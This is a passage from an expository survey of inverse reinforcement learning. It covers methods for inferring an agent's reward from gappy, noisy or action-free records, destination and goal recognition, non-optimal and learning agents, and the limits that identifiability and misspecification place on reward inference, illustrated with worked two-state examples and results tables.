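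An observer that starts from θ_B = 0 expects half a visit in the gap. Adding this to the 0.8 visits it saw gives an average of 1.3 per run, and the refitted θ_B is 0.62. With that reward, it expects 0.65 of a visit in the gap, so the average rises to 1.45 and θ_B to 0.97. After eight rounds, θ_B is within 0.01 of ln 4.

Each round of EM runs MaxEnt IRL in full. Fitting θ_B from scratch took about a dozen gradient steps, each with a planning run, so eight rounds take nearly a hundred planning runs (fewer if each fit starts from the previous answer). The problem is also no longer convex, so EM can settle on a reward that is only locally best. In a simulated test, Bogert and colleagues restarted EM from ten random rewards and kept the result with the highest entropy.

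In that test, a drone watched a fugitive cross a grid of 12 sectors but could not see its position or actions in the sectors under forest. The test compared EM with a version of MaxEnt IRL that left the hidden steps out of its counts, and with an earlier method that matched feature expectations over the visible sectors only. The measure was how much value an agent would lose by planning with the inferred reward. With up to 50 runs of five steps, the loss eventually fell to zero for EM and the earlier method, but stayed well above zero for MaxEnt IRL. This version of MaxEnt IRL never learns the weight of a feature that is active only in hidden sectors, because the gradient for that weight is zero. When the hidden sectors changed from run to run, only EM could be applied.

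Their second test hid part of the action. A person sorted 24 balls into two bins under motion-capture cameras. Half the balls were soft clay and needed a gentle grip, which the cameras couldn't measure. Each method inferred a reward from this one session, and a small robot arm then planned with the reward and sorted the balls itself:

| Method | Sorted correctly | Dropped | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
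| MaxEnt IRL, ignoring the grip | 23 | 1 | 11 |
| Earlier method for hidden states | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| EM | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| MaxEnt IRL, told the grip | 23 | 1 | 0 |

EM could infer the grip because a gentle grip takes longer on average, and the record included the time of each action. If both grips had taken equally long, the record would have contained almost no evidence about which one the person used.

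The learned reward was less accurate than the sorting. MaxEnt IRL with the grip supplied assigned gentle handling a weight of 0.50 for each of the two colours of clay ball, while EM assigned 0.37 for one and 0.01 for the other. The weight of 0.01 was enough to make the robot handle the second colour gently, but anyone reading the weights as a measure of what the person cared about would think that colour hardly mattered.

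### Long gaps

The number of ways to fill a gap grows exponentially with its length. Even in the two-place world, twenty unseen steps can be filled in more than a million ways. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, Mai, Low and colleagues (2019) avoid listing them by calculating the probability that the agent gets from each observed place to the next by any path. They then choose the reward that makes the observed places most probable.

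In the two-move example, the probability that a run ends in B is x/(1 + x), where x = exp(θ_B), whatever happened in the middle. Since 80% of runs end in B, the observer can work out that x must be 4 without filling in the middle of each run.

In larger worlds, the observer finds these probabilities by solving linear equations. The number of systems to solve for each candidate reward depends on the number of features and destinations, but not on the number of gaps. Mai and colleagues solve MaxEnt IRL's backward pass the same way instead of sweeping through the states repeatedly. On 1,832 taxi trips with no gaps, in a network of 7,288 road links, this took 1.5 seconds, compared with 96 seconds for value iteration. The inner loop is faster but still necessary, because the observer has to solve the equations again for every candidate reward.

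They then removed a continuous stretch from each trip and scored each method's reward by the probability it gave to the complete trips. When they removed less than 40% of the links on average, how a method treated the gaps made no visible difference, and even discarding them worked. At 90%, the exact calculation was clearly best. EM did worse than discarding the gaps because, to save time, it considered only replacement paths of up to five or eight links. For a long gap, these paths include at best the most direct routes, so the reward has to account for a directness that came from the observer's limit on path length.

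Discarding a gap worked better here than in the drone test because Mai and colleagues learned only from the links on either side of it, where the driver's choices were visible. In the drone test, MaxEnt IRL compared the feature counts of incomplete paths with those of complete ones, so the missing stretch in the forest added nothing to the observed counts. An observer with many short gaps can therefore often avoid EM by using only the unbroken pieces.

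### Sensors that report the wrong state

Latent maximum entropy assumes that the observer sees each step either perfectly or not at all. Many sensors instead give a reading that is probably right. Suppose the observer in the two-move example has a sensor that identifies the correct place 75% of the time. The agent is in B after 80% of its moves, so the sensor reads "B" for 65% of them (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25). If the observer treats these readings as correct, it estimates θ_B as 0.62 instead of 1.39, and a longer record doesn't correct the error.

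Replacing each reading with the most likely place is no better. B is so common that even a reading of "A" comes from B 57% of the time. The observer would therefore put the agent in B at every step, and no finite θ_B would fit that path.

*IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (Bogert, Gui and Doshi, 2022) describes a method that keeps both possibilities and weights them. It needs an observation function, which gives the probability of each reading in each situation. Bayes' rule combines this function with the current reward to give the probability of each path that could have produced the readings. The feature counts are averages over those paths, and the rest is the same EM loop. With θ_B at ln 4, a reading of "B" counts as 0.92 of a visit and a reading of "A" as 0.57. The average over all readings is 0.8 visits per move, which is the correct value.

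Shahryari and Doshi had already added an observation model to the EM method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*. Bogert, Gui and Doshi object that this version makes the readings part of the maximum entropy model. The exponential formula then describes paths and readings jointly, which makes the weights hard to interpret as a reward for the agent.

The observation function also lets the observer learn from missing readings. The figures of 0.2 and 0.8 for "A, unseen, B" assume that the sensor fails equally often everywhere. If trees cover only B, an unseen agent must be in B, so the record counts as two visits to B instead of 1.8.

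The 2022 experiment included such a case. A radio tower tracked a simulated fugitive through 11 locations, including a safe house. The signal became less accurate with distance, and a mountain range often blocked it completely. The researchers compared their method with three others: one that replaced each reading with the most likely location, one that discarded missed signals, and the 2016 EM method, which treated missed signals as gaps and the other readings as correct. With little noise, the 2016 method improved at first but stopped improving while its error was still fairly large. With heavy noise, none of the three improved much after the first few runs. Only the new method inferred accurate rewards at both noise levels.

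The simulation gave that method the exact observation function, which is a large advantage. In the two-move example, an observer who believes the sensor is right 65% of the time would conclude from the same readings that the agent always goes to B. One who believes it is always right would get θ_B = 0.62. Neither observer can tell from the readings alone which belief is correct. A laboratory can calibrate a camera by filming objects in known positions, but someone who relies on other people's sightings of an animal has no comparable test.

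*The Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (Bogert and Kothe, 2023) presents a later version of the theory and shows how assumptions about the reward can make up for a poor sensor. Its example has three places, and the sensor can't tell the first from the third. The readings show that the agent spends 12.5% of its time in the second place, but not how it divides the rest. If the reward treats the second and third places alike, the agent must also spend 12.5% of its time in the third, which leaves 75% for the first. The accuracy of these estimates depends on that assumption about the reward.

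Bogert and Kothe also say that their version of the problem is convex and so has a single solution, which would make restarts unnecessary. In their proof, they assume that a mixture of two maximum entropy distributions for the same features is also a maximum entropy distribution, which isn't true in general. In the two-move example, averaging the path probabilities for θ_B = 0 and θ_B = ln 4 gives a distribution that no value of θ_B produces.

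### Records without actions

Someone learning a task from online videos can see what happens but not the control signals that cause it. MaxEnt IRL and RelEnt IRL can work without those signals if the features describe only states. Copying a policy without them is harder because the copy has to produce actions.

*Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) recovers the missing actions with an inverse dynamics model, which estimates each action from the states before and after it. In the two-place world, an agent that moves from A to B must have taken the action "switch". For a robot, the learner first acts at random and records what each action does. It then labels every step of the demonstration with the most likely action and applies behaviour cloning to the result.

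They tested the method on four simulated tasks. Before seeing any demonstration, the learner took random steps to learn the dynamics of each task: 1,000 for CartPole, 2,000 for the mountain car, 5,000 for a robot arm that reaches for a target, and 500,000 for a four-legged "ant". It balanced the pole as well as the demonstrator did. On the mountain car it did worse than methods that had the demonstrator's actions, and on the ant it came close to GAIL, an adversarial imitation method. GAIL and a version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needed at least 40 times as many steps in the environment to reach the same performance.

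The method recovers a policy but not a reward, so the copied policy can fail when the environment changes. The learner also needs a body that works like the demonstrator's. A person can learn what steering does by driving another car, but can't learn which muscles a bird used to fly by moving their own arms.

Inferred actions can support IRL too, where the reward depends on what the agent does as well as where it is. But they are least reliable when outcomes are random. If the agent in A tries to switch and slips, the observer sees it stay and wrongly infers that it chose to stay. Bogert, Lin and colleagues reject filling in the most likely action for this reason and because two actions may have almost the same effects, as the firm and gentle grips did.

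### Inferring a reward from a summary

Sometimes the observer doesn't see the agent's path at all. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski give the example of Alice, who can take several routes to work and prefers some kinds of scenery to others. They ask whether an observer can learn anything about that preference from how long her commute takes. An observer with a map can learn something if the routes take different times, but not if the scenic route takes exactly as long as the motorway.

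A reward's likelihood is the probability that an agent with that reward would produce the observed summary. Calculating it exactly means adding up the probabilities of all paths that fit the summary, which is possible only in small worlds. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski propose two approximations. One simulates paths under each candidate reward and averages the probability that they would produce the summary. The other, approximate Bayesian computation, simulates whole data sets and checks how closely their summaries resemble the real one. Both require finding the best policy for each candidate reward before running the simulations. To limit the number of candidates, the algorithm fits a smooth surface to the results so far and uses it to choose the next reward to try.

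The first test used grids where an agent walked from the edge to the centre across several kinds of terrain. The observer knew where each walk began and how many steps it took, but not its path. It also knew the map and the reward for reaching the centre, and had to infer the agent's penalty for crossing each terrain. On small grids, both approximations recovered these penalties about as accurately as the exact calculation, and they still worked on grids too large for the exact calculation. In one example with two terrains, the step counts determined the ratio of the penalties well but left their overall size uncertain, which a method that returned a single best reward would not have shown.

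The second test used real people searching for an item in a computer menu. The researchers fitted a model of eye movements using only the time each search took and whether the item was in the menu. The model had three unknowns: how long the eyes rest on each point, how long selecting an item with the mouse takes, and how often the person remembers the menu's layout. They estimated that the eyes rest on each point for about 260 milliseconds, but the other two estimates were less certain.

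With the item present, the fitted model took 980 milliseconds on average, compared with 970 for the real users. But its eye movements were different. It made 3.1 per search, and the users made 2.2. With the item absent, the model made 1.4 and the users made 1.9. The algorithm hadn't used the users' recorded eye movements for fitting, so they are a fair test of behavior that the search times don't capture.

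### Using a known reward on part of a route

Incomplete records make it harder to learn a reward with any of these methods. But an observer who already has the reward can work out where the agent is going from a short piece of new behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues used MaxEnt IRL to learn the taxi drivers' road preferences from trips with known destinations, then used those preferences to predict the destination of a trip still in progress.

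Suppose a driver has gone from A to B and is on the way to an unknown destination d. By Bayes' rule,

P(d | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | d) P(d),

where P(d) is how likely the destination was before the trip began. Under MaxEnt IRL, a complete route has probability exp(θ·f)/Z(A→d), where Z(A→d) is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all routes from A to d. The probability of the part already driven is the sum over every way of completing it:

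P(path so far | d) = exp(θ·f(path so far)) × Z(B→d) / Z(A→d).

The first factor is the same for every destination, so it cancels, and

P(d | path so far) ∝ P(d) × Z(B→d) / Z(A→d).

The ratio of the two sums measures how much closer the driver has come to d, in terms of the inferred reward. A destination becomes more probable if the remaining routes to it are much better than the routes from the starting point were.

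For example, suppose each kilometre has a reward of −1, and two equally likely destinations lie 5 km from the start in opposite directions, with one route to each. After the agent travels 2 km towards the first, that destination is 3 km away and the other is 7 km away. The ratios are e^−3/e^−5 = e² and e^−7/e^−5 = e^−2, so the first destination is about 55 times as likely as the second. This calculation requires no new learning, but it needs the sums for every possible destination, and computing them requires the road map.

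Ziebart and colleagues tested it on trips that ended at one of five places around Pittsburgh. As the visible part of the route grew from nothing to 40%, accuracy in predicting the destination rose, staying between about 40% and 90%. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

In "Navigate Like a Cabbie", the destination could be anywhere in the area, which is much harder. The researchers measured the average distance between the predicted and true destinations for 1,881 trips. They compared MaxEnt IRL with Predestination, an earlier system that divides the map into square cells and assumes that drivers take efficient paths between them. The errors are in kilometres, and each prediction is the average position of the possible destinations, weighted by probability:

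| Share of trip seen | MaxEnt IRL | Predestination, 40 × 40 cells | Predestination, 80 × 80 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.70 | 7.74 | 8.69 |
| 20% | 5.81 | 7.53 | 7.27 |
| 40% | 5.01 | 5.77 | 5.28 |
| 60% | 4.70 | 4.83 | 4.46 |
| 80% | 3.98 | 4.12 | 3.95 |
| 90% | 3.32 | 3.79 | 3.69 |

The learned preferences helped most early in the trip. Later, the direction of travel predicted the destination nearly as well without them. Early predictions were very uncertain. With 10% of the trip visible, choosing the most probable destination under MaxEnt IRL gave an average error of 11.18 km, so the 6.70 km error came partly from hedging between places far apart. Taxi drivers' destinations are hard to predict because their passengers choose them. Most people visit fewer places, and an observer who knew their habits could start with a much better P(d).

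### Recognising goals without a reward

Predicting a destination is an instance of goal recognition, the problem of identifying from part of an agent's behaviour which of several goals it is pursuing. Many goal recognition systems assume that the agent takes a nearly optimal path. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives an example where this assumption is not enough. A person has two equally short routes to the grocery shop and always takes the one through a park to the north. If that person sets off east, anyone who knows the habit would say the goal is the office, but a system that assumes only efficiency can't tell whether it is the office or the shop.

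GRAIL, published in February 2026, learns such habits from past behaviour. It trains a separate policy for each goal on full trajectories of the agent pursuing that goal. Given the beginning of a new trajectory, it checks which policy's actions are closest to the agent's. It doesn't plan at this stage, so recognition is fast.

The researchers trained the policies in three ways: by behaviour cloning, by GAIL, and by adversarial IRL (AIRL), which also learns a reward. They compared them on a 9 by 9 grid with GRAQL, a system that learns the best actions for each goal by reinforcement learning. The scores below are for six possible goals. They are F1 scores, which combine false alarms and missed cases into one number, with 1 for perfect recognition. "Extra turns" means that the agent turned back and forth before each action, without changing its path:

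| Behaviour | Share seen | GRAQL | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra turns | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Extra turns | 20% | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Extra turns | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Shortest path | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Shortest path | 20% | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Shortest path | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

GRAIL and GRAQL differed most on a grid version of the park example with two goals. All three versions of GRAIL scored 1 after seeing 20% to 40% of the trajectory, while GRAQL scored between 0.3 and 0.5. GRAQL was usually the best for agents that took the shortest path to one of only two or four goals.

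Learning a reward brought no benefit here. AIRL scored slightly below GAIL in every grid test with extra turns or shortest paths, and GRAIL uses only AIRL's policy for recognition. Cloning took about 5 seconds of training per goal, compared with 240 for AIRL and 300 for GRAQL, and needed only seven demonstrations of each goal. Unlike the other two versions of GRAIL, it needed no practice in the environment, so someone who has only recordings could use it.

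These scores come from simulations in which the goals and dynamics stayed fixed. GRAIL can recognise only goals for which it has demonstrations, and each new goal needs a new policy. The taxi model could estimate the probability of a destination that no driver in the data had visited, because its reward applied to every road on the map.

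## Agents that err, learn or misjudge their surroundings

An observer needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the agent's reward leads to its actions, even with a complete record of those actions and enough computing power to plan as often as needed. The classic methods all assume that the agent follows one fixed policy, understands how its world works, and makes only certain kinds of mistake, if any. People and animals often break these assumptions, and a better record doesn't help an observer whose model is wrong.

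### What each method takes a mistake to be

The table gives the reward each method infers in the two-place examples when the agent goes to B on 80% of its moves, wherever it is:

| Method | Mistakes it allows | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's program | None | The same for A and B |
| MaxEnt IRL | Random ones, rarer the more they cost | B is worth ln 4 more than A |
| RelEnt IRL | Random ones, relative to the baseline | ln 4 with a uniform baseline, 0 if the baseline behaves like the agent |
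| SCIRL | Occasional departures from a usual action | The same as if the agent always went to B |

No method in the table can detect a systematic mistake. If an agent wants to be in B but goes to A on 80% of its moves out of habit, its record looks just like that of an agent that prefers A.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors in the behavioural model are harmless, meaning that the inferred reward still has the same best policies as the true one. It supposes that the observer knows the agent's policy perfectly. If the observer assumes that the agent is optimal, no departure from that assumption is harmless. The action-based model, the usual alternative to MaxEnt IRL, works for any agent that takes its best action more often than any other, however the agent divides its remaining choices. In the two-place world, moving to the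 better place 51% of the time would be enough.

A stricter test is whether the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly, including the bad ones. Under this test, the action-based model and the causal-entropy version of MaxEnt IRL tolerate only one error, a wrong guess about how random the agent is.

In the earlier example, three routes are equally good, and routes 1 and 2 begin on the same road. A driver who picks each starting road half the time takes route 3 twice as often as either of the others. MaxEnt IRL wrongly infers that route 3 is worth ln 2, or 0.69, more than the others, though the driver has no preference among them.

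### Several agents, none of them optimal

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), the observer sets an upper limit on how far each agent falls short of the best possible return, without modelling how mistakes arise. It keeps every reward consistent with all of these limits, and these rewards form the feasible reward set.

For each agent k, let d_k be the share of discounted time it spends on each state-action pair. A reward r is feasible if, for every agent, the best possible return exceeds the agent's own return, r·d_k, by at most the ceiling ε_k. Kim and colleagues write these conditions as one linear program, with the value of each state as an extra unknown, so there is no inner loop. To remove differences of scale, they require rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1.

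In the two-place world with γ = 0.9, let the reward depend only on the place. An agent that starts in A and goes to B on 80% of its moves spends 72% of its discounted time in B. The best policy for (θ_A, θ_B) = (0, 1) spends 90% there, so the agent falls short by 0.18. If the ceiling on its shortfall is 0.18, the feasible rewards run from (0, 1) to (0.625, 0.375), and some of them favour A. Adding an agent that goes to B on 95% of its moves, with a ceiling of 0.045, narrows the range to between (0, 1) and about (0.526, 0.474). But a ceiling of 0.1 for the first agent would have excluded (0, 1), which may be the true reward.

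Adding agents can only shrink the set, as long as their ceilings are correct. Kim and colleagues prove that the set approaches the right rewards if some mixture of the agents is close to optimal. They also prove that it can do so when no agent is close to optimal, provided the agents' mistakes differ enough. For every seriously wrong reward, there must be an agent whose shortfall would exceed its ceiling if that reward were the true one.

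They tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, each of which carries an agent to another cell. In one test, each new agent knew how to use one more portal than the last. In the other, each agent knew only one portal, and each knew a different one. The scores show how far the truly best policy falls short under the inferred reward, so lower is better:

| Agents | Method | 1 agent | 20 agents |
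|---|---|---|---|
| Each better than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each better than the last | MaxEnt IRL | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | MaxEnt IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |

MaxEnt IRL barely improves with 19 more specialists because it fits one reward to the pooled record, in which most agents ignore any given portal. The comparison is slightly uneven, though, because Kim and colleagues pick the reward in the feasible set under which the agents most outperform a poor baseline policy, and this criterion adds information.

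A test with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave a similar result. Five simulated demonstrators solved arithmetic problems with five tools, but each could use only one tool and made dummy calls for the rest. The researchers checked how often the trained model scored a correct answer above one with at most one wrong call. The feasible-set method did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. MaxEnt IRL averaged 32%, worse than guessing, presumably because four of the five demonstrators made dummy calls for any given tool.

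The weak point is setting the ceilings. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on a validation task. Someone watching a stranger has no such task, and can't tell how far the stranger's behavior is from optimal without knowing what the stranger wants.

### An agent that is still learning

Feature matching treats the whole record as if one policy produced it. Suppose the agent in the two-move example goes to B on 20% of its moves in its first 100 runs and on 80% in the next 100. The average is 50%, so MaxEnt IRL returns a reward of zero. An agent that starts at 80% and learns to avoid B has the same average. Averaging discards the direction of change, which would distinguish the two agents.

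Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, infer the reward from the changes. They assume that the agent learns by a version of REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy's parameters after each action:

new parameters = old parameters + α γᵗ R(s′) ∇ log π(a | s).

The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) points in the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. The learning rate α sets the size of the step, and R(s′) is the reward in the state the agent reached. An observer who knows everything else in the equation can solve for R(s′).

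For example, suppose the policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of going to B, and α is 0.1. The agent starts with a 50% chance of going to B and goes there on its first move. The gradient is 0.5, so the log-odds rise by 0.05R. If the probability of going to B is now 52.5%, the log-odds have risen by 0.1, and R is 2. But REINFORCE normally uses the total of all later rewards in place of R(s′), so for an agent that learns that way, the calculation would mix B's reward with the rewards of places the agent visited afterwards.

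A real observer sees the agent's actions but not their probabilities. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore group consecutive runs into bundles, clone one policy from each bundle, and compare the parameters of successive clones. A larger bundle gives a less noisy clone, but the agent's policy changes more within it. Their error bound accounts for both effects but is very loose. With the settings of their experiment, the bound is informative only if the agent's action probabilities shift by less than about 0.002 percentage points per run.

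The method worked better than the bound suggests. On a 7 by 7 grid, an agent learned over 5,000 runs to reach a corner with a reward of 20, crossing cells with penalties between 2 and 5. A new policy trained on the inferred reward earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for the original agent. The method recovered the rough shape of the reward from the first 750 runs, long before the agent had finished learning. The clones in the main test had the same network structure as the agent's policy. When the clones had twice as many hidden units, the average fell to 46.9.

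One advantage of observing a learning agent is that it tries actions a skilled agent never takes. A beginner in the two-place world sometimes stays in A, which shows the observer what staying there does. But the method requires a record of every state and action, and an agent that learns by gradient steps with a small, known learning rate. The developer of a learning program could meet these conditions, but someone watching a child or an animal learn could not.

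### An agent with false beliefs

An agent plans with the dynamics it believes in, which may be wrong. Suppose an agent in state A has one move left, and state B is worth ln 4 (about 1.39) while A is worth nothing. Switching to B always works, but the agent believes it works only a quarter of the time. Under the MaxEnt model, it switches on 59% of runs, compared with 80% if it knew the real dynamics. An observer who assumes that it does know them infers that B is worth 0.35 instead of 1.39. From this choice alone, the observer can't tell whether the agent underrates its chances or cares less about B.

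Herman and colleagues treat the reward, the agent's believed dynamics and the true dynamics as three separate unknowns. The probability of a recorded step is

π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a),

where the policy π depends on the reward and the agent's beliefs, and P is the true dynamics. Their algorithm adjusts all three to make the record as probable as possible. It can therefore learn about transitions that the record doesn't contain. If an agent takes long detours around a forest, the forest is probably hard to cross, even if the observer has never seen the agent try. The algorithm still has to solve the forward problem at every step.

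They tested it on a grid laid over a satellite image. Moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest, so the agent had to weigh shortcuts through the trees against longer but safer paths. The reward depended on the brightness of the ground and on the goal. Joint estimation needed far fewer demonstrations than causal-entropy IRL with dynamics estimated by counting transitions in the demonstrations. It also estimated the dynamics more accurately, and its results transferred better to a second image. RelEnt IRL did worst, probably because it treats chance outcomes as the agent's choices.

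In this experiment, however, the agent's beliefs were correct and the algorithm used that fact, so every recorded outcome was evidence about both the dynamics and the beliefs. When beliefs and dynamics differ, outcomes are evidence only about the dynamics, and the observer has to infer both the reward and the beliefs from the agent's choices. The experiment shows that an agent's behaviour can fill gaps in the observer's knowledge of the world, but it doesn't test whether the method can detect a false belief.

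Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that an observer can't infer both an agent's reward and its way of making mistakes from one set of behaviour, even if the observer prefers the simplest combined explanation.

### Sightings of something else

The observer can also attribute to the agent something that another person or object did. Suppose the agent in the two-place world goes to B on 80% of its moves, but half of all sightings are really of a bystander who never leaves A. Only 40% of the sightings are then in B, and MaxEnt IRL gives θ_B = −0.41, as if the agent disliked B.

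*A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (Bogert and Doshi, 2021) addresses scenes where the observer can't remove everything that might cause a false sighting. The observer lists all these possible sources and gives each sighting a probability of coming from each source. The algorithm, which extends the EM method for hidden data, then alternates between estimating the agent's path, learning what each source typically looks like, and updating the reward.

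Their main test was a simulation of a robot arm sorting good onions from blemished ones. The camera also picked up other onions and passers-by, including one in a shirt the same blue as the arm's gripper. The researchers guessed the source probabilities from clues such as the size of a patch of colour. With four or more recorded sorts, the error was very low. A method closer to common practice, which takes the most likely state and action at each moment, did not improve with more recordings.

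The researchers also put a mirror behind the arm so that the camera could sometimes see an onion when something blocked the direct view. The algorithm can learn to use such reflections without a description of the mirror. But it can't handle a source missing from the list, and it began with the help of recordings of the arm in an empty scene, which few observers outside a workshop could make.

### What a perfectly known policy leaves open

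Now suppose that the behavioural model is right, the agent's beliefs are true, and the observer knows the policy exactly. The reward is still ambiguous. For an agent that follows the causal-entropy model, Cao and colleagues describe all the rewards that fit. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Then

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly the observed policy, with v as the agent's value function. No other rewards do. That leaves one free number for each state, which matches the earlier count of unknowns in the two-place world.

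The table gives three rewards that fit an agent with γ = 0.9 that goes to B on 80% of its moves:

| | v = 0 everywhere | v(A) = 10, v(B) = 0 | Reward depends only on the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −1.61 | −0.61 | 0 |
| A, switch | −0.22 | 9.78 | 0 |
| B, stay | −0.22 | −0.22 | 1.54 |
| B, switch | −1.61 | −10.61 | 1.54 |
| Moves to B if γ were 0.5 | 80% | 99.5% | 68% |

An observer cannot tell these rewards apart by watching the agent longer at γ = 0.9. The last row shows why watching it at a different discount factor can help. An agent that cares less about the future gives less weight to v(s′), which reveals how much of an action's appeal came from its immediate reward. If the observer saw the agent go to B on 68% of its moves at γ = 0.5, only the last reward would fit, up to an added constant.

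A second set of dynamics can have the same effect. In either case, Cao and colleagues' theorem requires the two environments to be "value-distinguishing", meaning that the only change to the free numbers that still fits both policies is adding a constant. In the two-place world, almost any difference between the environments is enough. But if there is a third place, C, and the environments differ only in how reliably the agent can move between A and B, comparing the two policies reveals v(B) − v(A) and leaves v(C) free.

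Two environments that barely differ are of little practical use, because they magnify the effect of errors in the estimated policies. In the two-place world, the gap between the rewards is the change in the log-odds of going to B divided by the change in γ. With 2,500 recorded moves at γ = 0.9 and another 2,500 at γ = 0.5, the estimate of the gap, which is 1.54, is typically off by about 0.16. If the second discount factor is 0.89 instead of 0.5, the estimate is typically off by about 7.

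An observer can rarely change how much an agent cares about the future. A closed road or a new bus line changes the dynamics, though the agent has to know about the change. The observer could also find several agents with the same reward in different circumstances, which is the subject of *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), but would then have to assume that their rewards are the same.

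Cao and colleagues show that the change in an agent's behaviour as a deadline approaches can also determine its reward up to a constant, if the deadline and the final reward are known. On the last move, only the immediate reward counts. On the move before, the agent also considers where it will be next, so comparing the two moves separates immediate from future reward. In a deterministic world where the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d moves, d + 1 moves are enough, which means two moves in the two-place world.

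### How far a wrong model distorts the reward

These theorems assume that the observer has the right behavioural model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how far off the inferred reward can be when the model is slightly wrong. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. A typical unrelated pair is about 0.5 apart.

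If the observer uses even a slightly wrong discount factor or slightly wrong dynamics, there is provably no guarantee that the inferred reward will be within a distance of 0.5 of the true one. This is true for the optimality, action-based and causal-entropy models. A wrong guess about how random the agent is does not affect this distance, because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward.

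A small error in the discount factor can greatly change the predicted behaviour. For example, suppose an agent chooses once between a single payment of 100 and a payment of 10 at every step forever, starting immediately. With γ = 0.9, both are worth 100, so the agent picks each half the time. An observer who knows the size of the single payment but thinks γ is 0.89 concludes that the stream pays 11 per step. With the correct discount factor, that stream would be worth 110, and the MaxEnt model predicts that the agent would choose it more than 99.99% of the time. The inferred payment is only a tenth too high, but it changes the prediction this much because the agent's choice depends on a small difference between two large values.

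The damage depends on the size of the rewards. If every reward were a hundred times smaller, the same mistake would change the prediction only from 50% to 52.5%. The damage also depends on which rewards the observer considers possible. In the two-place world, if the reward depends only on the place, using 0.89 instead of 0.9 changes the inferred gap from 1.54 to 1.56. Skalse and Abate prove their theorems for the worst case over all rewards, and note that ruling some rewards out in advance may avoid it. The observer then has to be sure that it has not ruled out the true reward.

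Small errors in the policy itself can be just as serious when measured by this distance. In the two-move example, an agent with θ_B = 0.01 goes to B on 50.25% of its moves, and one with θ_B = −0.01 does so on 49.75%. Their preferences are opposite, so the distance between them is 1, yet an observer would need well over 100,000 moves to tell either from an agent with no preference. This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the measure ignores the strength of preferences, and an agent that barely prefers B loses very little if somebody concludes that it prefers A.

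Skalse and Abate conclude that observers should be cautious when using IRL to learn an agent's preferences, and should examine the inferred rewards closely. The feasible-set method of Kim and colleagues removes one source of error because it doesn't model how mistakes arise. But its linear program includes the discount factor and the dynamics, so an error in either can still exclude the true reward.
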